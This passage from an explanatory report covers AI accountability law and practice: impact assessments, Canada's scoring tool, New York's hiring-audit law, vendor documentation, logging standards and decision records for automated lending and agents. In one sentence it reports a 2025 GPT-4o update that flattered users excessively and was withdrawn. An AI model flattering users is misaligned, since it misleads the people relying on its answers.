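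The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, reconsider it every year and publish a summary. The second ground could be broad, because an agency with a large backlog could describe almost any delay as an impediment.

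ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives voluntary guidance on when to start an assessment, whom to involve, how to document intended use and foreseeable misuse, and who should approve the result. Companies cannot be certified against it because it contains only recommendations. It is most useful where the law requires deployers to do an assessment but gives little help with the method.

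| Instrument | Who must assess | Outside consultation | Who sees the result | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, public service providers, credit scorers, life and health insurers | Not required | Market surveillance authority; public bodies also register a summary | When an element changes |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Any organisation planning high-risk processing | Affected people, "where appropriate" | Regulator, on request or if high risk remains | When the risk changes |
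| California, section 7152 | Covered businesses, for listed activities | Optional | Regulator gets yearly counts, and the report on request | Every three years; within 45 days of a material change |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Users and the public, where appropriate | OMB on request | On the agency's own schedule |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | Earns points | The public | On a schedule, and when function or scope changes |
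| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody; voluntary | Recommended | The organisation decides | At planned intervals and after changes |

### Canada's assessment as an algorithm

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment uses arithmetic to judge a system's overall risk. It applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal department uses to make or support an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The department fills in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to check that the answers still match the system it has built. It publishes the final version.

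The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current scoring, dated May 2026. The answers to 65 risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth at most 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consultations, data checks and audit trails. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

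The department deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points. Otherwise, the final score equals the raw score. The department then divides the final score by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the level. The duties in the last column come from the directive that the questionnaire supports.

| Level | Percentage | Approximate points | Main duties |
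|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25 | 0–42 | Publish a general explanation of common decisions |
| II, moderate | 26–50 | 43–84 | Also: expert review, notice to clients, individual explanation of refusals |
| III, high | 51–75 | 85–126 | Also: a person makes the final decision; the department's top official approves the system |
| IV, very high | 76–100 | 127–169 | Also: more extensive expert review; the Treasury Board approves the system |

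The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is open-source software, so a private lender can use it too. If the lender were a federal department, its answers might produce the following scores. The maximums are official, and the lender's scores are illustrative.

| Area | Maximum | Lender | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 9 | Some applicants are financially vulnerable |
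| System | 17 | 8 | An outside vendor developed the model |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | The method is a trade secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 3 | The system decides on access to credit |
| Impact | 52 | 33 | Refusals are automatic and can have lasting effects |
| Data | 55 | 32 | The model combines personal data from several sources |
| Total | 169 | 96 | |

A score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the lender at Level III. A person must make the final decision at that level, so the lender would have to stop its automatic refusals. But if the lender earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 81.6, or 48%, which puts it at Level II, where the system can refuse people by itself. With 61 points, it would get no deduction and stay at Level III, so a single point could determine whether a loan officer reads the file of the applicant who scored 596.

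The deduction has this effect only when the raw score is slightly above a threshold. A more general weakness is that the scoring adds up very different things. Data questions carry slightly more points than impact questions. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points elsewhere would get 52 out of 169, or 31%, and be assigned to Level II. Such a system is unlikely, but the example shows how much modest scores in other areas can lower the level assigned to a system that severely affects people.

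The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it rewards ignorance on risk questions, because a department that has not found out whether its decisions are reversible gets a lower risk score than one that knows they are irreversible.

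Fixed scoring still has advantages over an open-ended essay. Departments that give the same answers get the same impact level, outsiders can check the total, and a high score triggers duties that the project team cannot negotiate away.

### What published assessments contain

Publication lets readers see how carefully a department filled in the form. Canada's unemployment insurance programme, for example, reviews about 300,000 claims a year after receiving new information about them. The department trained a model to predict whether a review would raise the claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the claims in the "no change" group so that officers could concentrate on the rest.

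Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the project a raw score of 30, or Level I, under an older version of the questionnaire. Data questions account for 18 of those points. The effect on claimants' economic interests added one point, for "little to no impact", as did the effect on the environment.

In explaining that answer, the department reports that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that in the worst case it misclassifies someone who is owed a higher benefit. The form does not give an estimate of how many people this would affect. If the figure means that one in ten closed claims should have led to a change, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid. The department planned random spot checks and would recalculate a claim if the claimant inquired. But Level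 I requires no notice to claimants, so an underpaid person would have little reason to inquire.

Other answers suggest that nobody was expected to read them closely. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog and helping officers answers six questions, including what the public benefit is, why automation was chosen, and why the effects on people's rights would be small. The department had consulted no one outside government. The form lists no trade-offs between the interests of claimants and those of the programme.

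This form shows that a department can complete the process and receive the lowest level without estimating the main harm. Publication is useful because it lets an outsider find the problem in an hour. One form cannot show how typical such answers are or whether the assessment changed anything earlier in the design.

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to learn how the immigration agency's systems affect decisions about his clients. The research is published on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site.

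### Evidence on data protection assessments

Data protection assessments are harder to study because the GDPR does not require organisations to publish them. The best evidence comes from disputes in which a court or regulator obtained the assessment, and these cases are probably worse than average.

South Wales Police carried out an assessment before using live facial recognition on crowds in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the assessment inadequate under the police equivalent of Article 35. The force had wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe people's right to privacy, so it had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to deal with them. The court also found that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. Although the assessment did not stop a flawed deployment, it gave the judges a written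 account of the force's reasoning to criticise.

The UK data protection regulator took a similar approach to My AI, a chatbot from the social media company Snap. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice that Snap might have failed to assess the risks properly, particularly to children. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case the following year. The intervention clearly improved the assessment, but its effect on users is less certain because the chatbot remained available throughout.

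### New York City's bias audits

New York City took a narrower approach, requiring employers to measure one kind of harm, bias, and publish the results. *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use a tool only if it has been independently audited within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

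The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the lender uses a tool to screen candidates for its own jobs. The tool advances 80 of 200 men, a rate of 0.40, and 45 of 150 women, a rate of 0.30. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that only produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

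US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The lender's tool, at 0.75, falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the lender could publish the result and keep using the tool. The city relied instead on publicity, the risk of lawsuits under other laws, and candidates' ability to apply elsewhere.

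### Few employers published anything

To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

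Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude from these numbers that employers are widely disobeying the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software in different ways, one may need an audit and the other may not. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its tool, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the score. A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers the tool exempt, or that it is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

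The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole job market. Because the students did not submit applications, they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published audits were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that some employers published only good results, since bad results could help someone sue them for discrimination. In a companion study, auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer in the sample had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the research began.

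A larger collection of audits gives a less favourable picture. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low ratio is enough to put the audit in the 53%. The collection also covered another year.

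### What the audits left out

Even the published ratios are less reliable than they appear. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some candidates. Suppose another 50 candidates in the lender's example did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45/200 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.56. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 95/200 and the ratio 1.19. The reported ratio of 0.75 could therefore reflect either severe discrimination against women or an advantage for them.

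Using the same method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that this case is extreme, because it assigns all the missing candidates to one group. When they assumed that the missing candidates resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which reveal nothing about how the tool treats applicants. Measuring scores against the median can also hide differences between groups. A tool might place men and women above the median equally often while placing far fewer women than men in the top 5%, the group that an employer with many applicants would interview.

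### The enforcement audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called it "ineffective". The auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

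The department had also looked at 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This finding matters beyond New York because all outside review depends on reviewers who know what to look for. Since all 32 companies had published audits, the count excludes employers that ignored the law completely.

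Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, describe the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Low complaint numbers are weak evidence of compliance if most callers cannot get through and candidates do not know that a tool rejected them.

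Enforcement may become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a larger budget, more staff, a research division that can handle complex data, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities.

The law did affect some employers without enforcement. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some stopped using automated hiring tools altogether. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped candidates, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

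### Box-ticking and how to prevent it

Critics of impact assessments object that the organisation wanting to launch a system also judges its risks. Its staff have an incentive to understate the harms, and a completed form can make a careless decision look responsible. The Canadian benefits form and the audits based on invented data give this criticism considerable support. Defenders usually reply that publication, outside review and consultation can keep the assessor honest, but the evidence for each is mixed.

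Publication exposed weaknesses in the Canadian form and allowed Gerchick and colleagues to recalculate New York's results. But it also gives organisations a reason to avoid discovering or disclosing bad results. New York made this easier by letting employers decide whether the law covered them and by keeping no central list of audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would post it on a public website, and that old versions stay available. The regulator could then notice when an employer stopped filing, but finding employers that never filed would still require inspections or a rule that employers register any claim to be exempt.

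Outside review has a better record where the reviewer has expertise and power. The Court of Appeal and the Comptroller both found faults that others had missed, but only after the systems had been used on the public. The GDPR requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before deployment, but only if the organisation itself concludes that a high risk remains. If it underestimates the risk, the review that would correct the mistake doesn't happen. Random checks of finished assessments would avoid this problem and cost far less than reviewing them all.

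Consultation can give the project team information it lacks. Someone who has lived on benefits knows that a two-week delay can mean missed rent, while a developer may record the delay as minor and reversible. But most of the instruments make consultation optional, and none lets the people consulted veto the project.

Amsterdam tried all of these methods on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, brought in outside experts and consulted a council that represented benefit recipients, which opposed the project. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. The assessment worked because officials measured the harm on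 real applications and were willing to cancel a project after years of work.

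## System documentation and the record of each decision

An impact assessment is a forecast, and checking it later requires knowing what the system was and what it did. System documentation describes the model: its purpose, training data, known weaknesses and changes over time. A decision record describes one case, such as a lender's refusal of an applicant who scored 596. An investigator often needs both. The decision record might show that the lender used version 4.2 of the model, while the documentation shows that version 4.2 performs badly on self-employed people.

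### What the EU requires a vendor to write

From December 2027, Article 11 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling it, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. They include:

- the intended purpose and the version
- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
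- signed and dated test reports
- accuracy for the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system
- foreseeable unintended outcomes
- changes over the system's life

A provider that built on another company's pre-trained model has to explain in the documentation how it used or altered that model. Small firms can use a simplified form.

The vendor writes the technical documentation for regulators, who can demand it, and does not have to show any of it to the lender. Article 13 requires the vendor to give the lender instructions for use. These cover the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy and known risks, the data it needs, how to interpret its output, how people should oversee it and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

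Some of the most useful items are conditional. The instructions must describe performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The vendor could therefore have an error rate for people with short credit histories in its file but leave it out of the instructions, even though the lender needs that figure for its impact assessment. A large bank can probably insist on getting it in the contract, but a small lender may have to run its own tests.

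### Colorado's shorter list

The Colorado General Assembly requires less documentation, but the developer must give it to the deployer. It includes a statement of uses, limitations and categories of training data, and whatever information the deployer reasonably needs to inform people after an adverse outcome. If the developer withholds any of that information, it must tell the deployer.

The developer must also notify deployers of a "material update" within a reasonable time. This means a change that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to affect the system's results in its intended use. It can be a change to the model, a default setting or the documentation. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count unless they have that effect. The developer may publish release notes instead of writing to each customer, as long as it tells every customer that the notes are out. The statute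 does not require advance notice, so the lender could learn of a change after it has taken effect.

A developer's own records must include version identifiers, changelogs (lists of what changed in each version) and the update notices it sent. A deployer has a vaguer duty to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", which "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. Neither of the statute's lists mentions the inputs or output of a particular decision.

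The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, in the draft of August 2026, would let a refused applicant request every specific piece of personal data used in the decision, including her score and all the inputs about her. A lender would therefore need to keep those inputs to answer her request.

### From model maker to lender

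Many vendors build their products on a large language model made by another company. The model maker then has to pass the information to the vendor, and the vendor has to pass it to the lender.

EU law has rules for the information passed from model maker to vendor to lender. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document their capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Article 25(4) will require the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Article 13 covers what the vendor tells the lender. Most free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53, so a vendor that uses one may have to rely on whatever the model's maker chose to publish.

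Colorado's statute mentions only developers and deployers. The August draft added a "midstream developer", which is a company that builds a covered system into its own covered product and supplies that product to someone else. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, listed this addition among the draft's main features. A midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation for each covered component, and pass all of it on. The duty would apply if the customer configures the product further before using it. The Department's example is a company that builds applications on other firms' language models and sells them to customers, who then add their own data. The hypothetical lender sets its own cut-off of 620, which probably counts as configuration too.

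### Where the chain breaks

The draft duty assumes that the model maker has documents to hand over, and often it may not. The statute requires documentation from a developer only if it marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise supplied the system for use in consequential decisions. A company whose component ends up in such a system without its actual knowledge is not a developer at all. A firm that sells general access to a language model could fall outside both provisions, and the vendor would then have nothing to pass on. (The draft also cites the wrong section of the statute. It refers to developer documents created under section 1704, which covers deployers' notices, when the developer's duty is in section 1702.)

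Trade secrets cause another gap. The developer can withhold them if it notifies the deployer, and the deployer need not tell the applicant about data sources that the developer never disclosed to it. The applicant may therefore never learn where the data came from, even if everyone obeys the law. The August draft would narrow this gap by requiring the developer to cite its legal authority for withholding information and to provide enough information without revealing the secret. For example, the vendor could withhold the exact weight of an unpaid debt but tell the lender that unpaid debts are among the strongest factors.

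The allowance for missing vendor information covers details such as the version number, but the lender must still describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. Under the August draft, a deployer that cannot explain how the system influenced the decision has not complied, although it may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it is doing so. A lender therefore takes a legal risk when it buys a model that the vendor cannot explain.

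The sharpest dispute concerns data sources. The October draft required deployers to identify each source by name, including individual data brokers, courts and employers. It also presumed that a deployer knew where its vendors and brokers had obtained their data. Crenshaw replied that large deployers might find this impossible. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted them to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records", or at least to name only the firm that supplied the data directly. Crenshaw argued that the statute's reference to "types, categories, and sources" would make no sense if deployers had to name every source.

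That reading of the statute is weak, because the categories are types of data, and listing them does not show who supplied the data. The practical complaint is better, because a lender knows which credit bureau it used but may not know that the bureau got its record of a debt from a collector that had bought the debt from a shop. The applicant does need the collector's name, since the bureau may only be repeating the collector's mistake. US credit reports normally name the firm that reported each debt. A reasonable rule would have the lender record its direct supplier and any earlier source identified in the supplier's data.

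### What Article 12 requires the system to log

Documentation of a model, however complete, does not show what the model did on a particular occasion. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, explains that these logs are meant to identify emerging risks and significant modifications, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

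Article 12 of the AI Act does not list explaining a decision to the person it affected among the purposes of logging. A vendor could arguably comply by logging errors, version changes and the distribution of scores, without storing enough to show why one applicant scored 596. The pressure to keep details of individual cases comes mostly from other rules, such as the rights to an explanation in the GDPR and in Article 86 of the AI Act, because a lender needs those details to explain its decision.

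The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Logs for these systems must record at least when each period of use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data behind each match, and who verified the result. With these records, an outsider can trace a wrongful stop to a particular image and to the people who verified the match. The Act sets no such minimum for credit scoring, hiring or benefits.

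The system has to log input data only for searches that produced a match. This spares passers-by from having their faces stored, which is a good reason for the limit. It also means the logs cannot show how often the system failed to recognise someone on the watchlist.

### The draft logging standards

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards, and two are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how they relate. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, supplies the technical content. The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the AI Act. If the European Commission cites the finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, vendors that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

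CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines an event broadly, as any change in a state or set of circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. This is useful for a lender, because a credit bureau that fails to respond can affect a score as much as one that sends bad data. The draft's examples include changes in inputs, accuracy, security and data quality. The provider must study the hazards the system could create, choose a suitable level of traceability, with extra requirements where the harm would be irreversible, and keep reconsidering which events to log.

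The draft's notion of traceability follows Article 12 closely. The logs must allow "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" for the provider or a regulator to confirm that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose the applicant's score was low because the credit bureau listed a debt that she had already paid. The model was the right version and worked as intended, so the logs could meet this standard without helping anyone find the mistake.

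ISO/IEC 24970 focuses more on faults. VDE's summary of the draft from late 2025 describes logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. An error entry contains the error's code, message and severity, the operation that failed, any retries or fallback, and the steps taken to recover. Other information includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format.

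An engineer would want all of this after the software update that garbled the income field in the lender's system. It would help less with the paid debt, which the software received as "unpaid". The software calculated a score of 596, correctly found that this was less than 620, and refused the loan. It produced no error code because there was no technical fault.

Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the international draft, was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 and has since reached the final-draft stage. The European draft went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027, which would give vendors six months before the high-risk duties start. If it were delayed again by as long, the duties would start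 before it was published.

### A record of one refusal

The lender can design a decision record without waiting for the standards. It can list the questions that the applicant, a reviewer, a regulator or its own engineers might later ask, and store the information needed to answer each one. The record for the applicant who scored 596 might look like this.

| Field | What the lender stores | Question it answers later |
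|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 48213; 9 March 2027, 14:32:07 | Which rules applied, and when was the notice due? |
| Input snapshot | Monthly income $3,400; one unpaid debt of $1,150; 28% of credit limit in use | Were the facts about her correct? |
| Sources | Payroll service for income; credit bureau report fetched at 14:31:52 for the rest | Who supplied a wrong fact, and who can correct it? |
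| Processed inputs | Income 3.4 (thousands); unpaid debts 1; credit use 28 | Did the lender's software alter the data before scoring? |
| Model version | Vendor's model, version 4.2 | Who else did this version score? |
| Threshold version | Rule 7: refuse under 620; in force since 1 February | Did the lender apply the right cut-off, and who approved it? |
| Output | Score 596, with the main factors | How close was she, and what lowered the score? |
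| Human action | None; automatic refusal | Did a person take part in the decision? |
| Notice | Refusal notice, template 3; emailed 11 March | Did the lender tell her the right reasons in time? |

The input snapshot has to be a copy. Suppose the applicant paid the debt in January, but the bureau did not correct its file until 20 March. If the lender stored only a link to the file, a reviewer who opened it in April would find no unpaid debt and might conclude that the model had malfunctioned. A copy would show that the lender received outdated information. The applicant can see from the source field where to get it corrected, so that the next lender doesn't refuse her as well.

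Comparing the inputs before and after processing is the quickest way to find the garbled income field, so the lender should store both. If the payroll service reported $3,400 and the model received 0.34, the fault lies in the lender's software. With only the processed value, an investigator could not tell whether the payroll service, the lender or the applicant had made the mistake. The lender should also record when a value was missing and what its software used instead.

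If nobody reviewed the file, the human-action field should contain "none", because a blank could also mean that somebody reviewed it and forgot to record it. Whether somebody reviewed the file can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. In Colorado, a note of what a loan officer read before deciding can help the lender rebut the presumption that the score influenced the outcome. If the applicant later asks for human review, the record of that review should have the same case number as the original decision.

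A business could also use these fields to answer most of what Californians can ask about decisions covered by the state's rules. Zweifel-Keegan describes a right to learn the output, the parameters that generated it, and how the business used it.

The lender also needs to include the length of the applicant's credit history in every record, even for applicants it approved, so that it can monitor the group its impact assessment identified. It cannot reliably add this later, because credit files change.

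The records cost little to store. If each takes 50 kilobytes, a year's 100,000 applications fill 5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. It is harder to get version information from the vendor and to protect the records, which amount to a detailed financial file on every applicant.

### Why the score alone is not enough

Many systems store only the result. A simplified model shows how much that loses. Suppose the vendor's model were this formula:

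score = 640 + 10 × monthly income in thousands − 50 × number of unpaid debts − percentage of credit limit in use

The applicant's score is 640 + 34 − 50 − 28 = 596. Another applicant earns $2,600 a month, has no unpaid debts and uses 70% of his credit limit. His score is 640 + 26 − 0 − 70, which is also 596. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell that the applicants fell short for different reasons. The reasons matter because correcting the record of her paid debt raises the first applicant's score to 646 and gets her the loan, while the second applicant has nothing to correct if his data are accurate.

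The record also needs to include the model version and the cut-off used with the inputs. Suppose that in June the vendor reduces the penalty for an unpaid debt from 50 points to 30, and the lender lowers its cut-off to 610. In July an investigator enters the applicant's original data into the current system, which gives her a score of 616 and approves the loan. The investigator might conclude that the software failed in March, when it actually worked correctly and the model and cut-off have changed since. With version 4.2 and the old cut-off, the investigator would get a score of 596 and a refusal.

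The same problem can arise when a lender reconsiders a decision after correcting an applicant's data. Colorado's August draft describes reconsideration as repeating the decision-making process with the correct data, but does not specify a model version. If the lender uses the newest model, the result may change because of the correction, the update or both. Running the corrected data through both versions would show which.

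A version number also isn't enough to reproduce a score unless someone kept the model. Colorado's list of developer records covers identifiers, changelogs and notices, but it doesn't mention the model itself. Annex IV of the AI Act likewise requires a description of the system but not a working copy. If the vendor deletes version 4.2, the lender can read what changed but cannot recalculate the score.

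The lender can protect itself by having the vendor agree to keep old versions running for as long as applicants can challenge decisions. It can also store the contribution of each factor when the system makes the decision: plus 34 for income, minus 50 for the debt and minus 28 for credit use. These figures remain available after the model is gone. They are exact for a simple formula but estimates for more complex models.

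### Language models and chance

If a language model writes the lender's one-page summaries for loan officers, its input includes the applicant's documents, the prompt (the instructions the lender wrote), and perhaps passages that the software retrieved from the lender's credit policy. The record should include the full text of all of these. For the prompt, a template version number is enough if the lender keeps every version and stores the text the software inserted. The lender should store the policy passages themselves, since the policy may have changed by the time anyone checks.

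The output needs special care because a language model can give different answers to the same input. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the next word in a description of the applicant's finances has a 60% chance of being "stable" and a 40% chance of being "erratic", about four runs in ten will call her finances erratic.

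A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours more likely words. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In the example, the probability of "stable" rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 100%.

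The lender must store the page the loan officer read in March, because an investigator who later regenerates the summary and gets "stable" cannot tell from that what the officer saw. Regenerating it many times is still useful. If 100 runs produce "erratic" 40 times, the applicant's chances depended partly on luck, which is a fault in the process even if the page the officer saw was defensible.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make its output repeatable. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

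He and colleagues traced the problem to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can change the last digits of the total. This is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may differ. So the applicant's summary could depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

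The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The new calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A lender that runs its own model could accept that delay, but one that rents access to a model is limited to what the vendor offers.

### Updates that keep the old name

A provider can change a rented model without the lender doing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a decision record containing only that name would not show which version the lender had used.

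Many vendors also sell dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, and a lender should use one for consequential decisions. The record should contain both the version the lender's software requested and the version the vendor's server reported using. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for software logs, has separate fields for these in its conventions for generative AI. A mismatch can reveal an unexpected change. If the two names match, the lender has to look for changes in the outputs.

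A lender can detect changes in an AI tool by using a fixed set of test cases. Suppose it runs 200 old applications through the tool every morning and compares the results with the previous day's. About three verdicts normally change by chance. If 31 change one morning, the model has probably changed, and the lender can mark every decision since the previous test for checking. The stored test results become part of the system's documentation and show when its behaviour changed, even if the vendor never announced an update.

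### What to log when an agent does the work

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software along the way. Each such use is a tool call. A lending agent might read the application, fetch bank statements, look up the employer in a company register, run the scoring model and write a recommendation.

An agent's final recommendation may not show which step mattered. Suppose the agent searches for the applicant's employer and finds another company with the same name, which is being wound up. It then recommends refusal because her employment is "uncertain". The mistake is visible only in the search result, not in her application or score. The record therefore needs the time, exact request and full response for every tool call, along with the permission under which the agent acted. If a person approved a step, the record should also show what was on that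 person's screen.

Standard logging tools may leave out this material. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not capture the text of prompts and responses unless the user turns this on, because the text may be sensitive and very long. This default is sensible for diagnosing a slow website, but a lender that keeps it would know only that the agent searched the register at 14:31 and took 0.8 seconds, not which company it found.

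Even with a complete log, it can be hard to find what caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together, and people marked which agent had caused each failure and at which step. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify the same agent and step from the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores probably understate what is possible now. But the task is still hard, because a small early mistake can look reasonable until its effects appear many steps later.

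When designing the agent, the lender can make the search easier by numbering the steps and requiring the agent to cite the relevant step for each factual statement in its recommendation. "Employment uncertain (step 6)" takes a reviewer straight to the wrong company. The reviewer should still check other steps, since the agent may cite the wrong one. The lender should also keep any reasoning the model writes out, but that reasoning does not prove what determined the result.

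### When exact replay is impossible

Replay means running the system again and getting the same output. Reconstruction means establishing from records what the system received, what it did and how this led to the decision. Replay is good evidence for a reconstruction, but a reconstruction can succeed without it.

| System | Is exact replay possible? | What to record if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring model, with the old version kept | Yes | |
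| Fixed scoring model, with the old version deleted | No | Factor contributions at the time; results on test cases |
| Language model on the lender's own computers | Yes, with the same model, software, hardware and settings, and calculations unaffected by batch size | Full input and output; settings |
| Language model rented from a vendor | Usually not | Full input and output; reported version; results of repeated runs |
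| Agent that uses live websites or databases | No, because the sources change | Every tool request and response; the order of steps |

The lender can still partially replay an agent's run, using the stored responses in place of the live sources. The agent receives the same bank statements and the same wrong company as it did in March. If it requests something it did not request the first time, there will be no stored response, and the replay has to stop or continue with new information.

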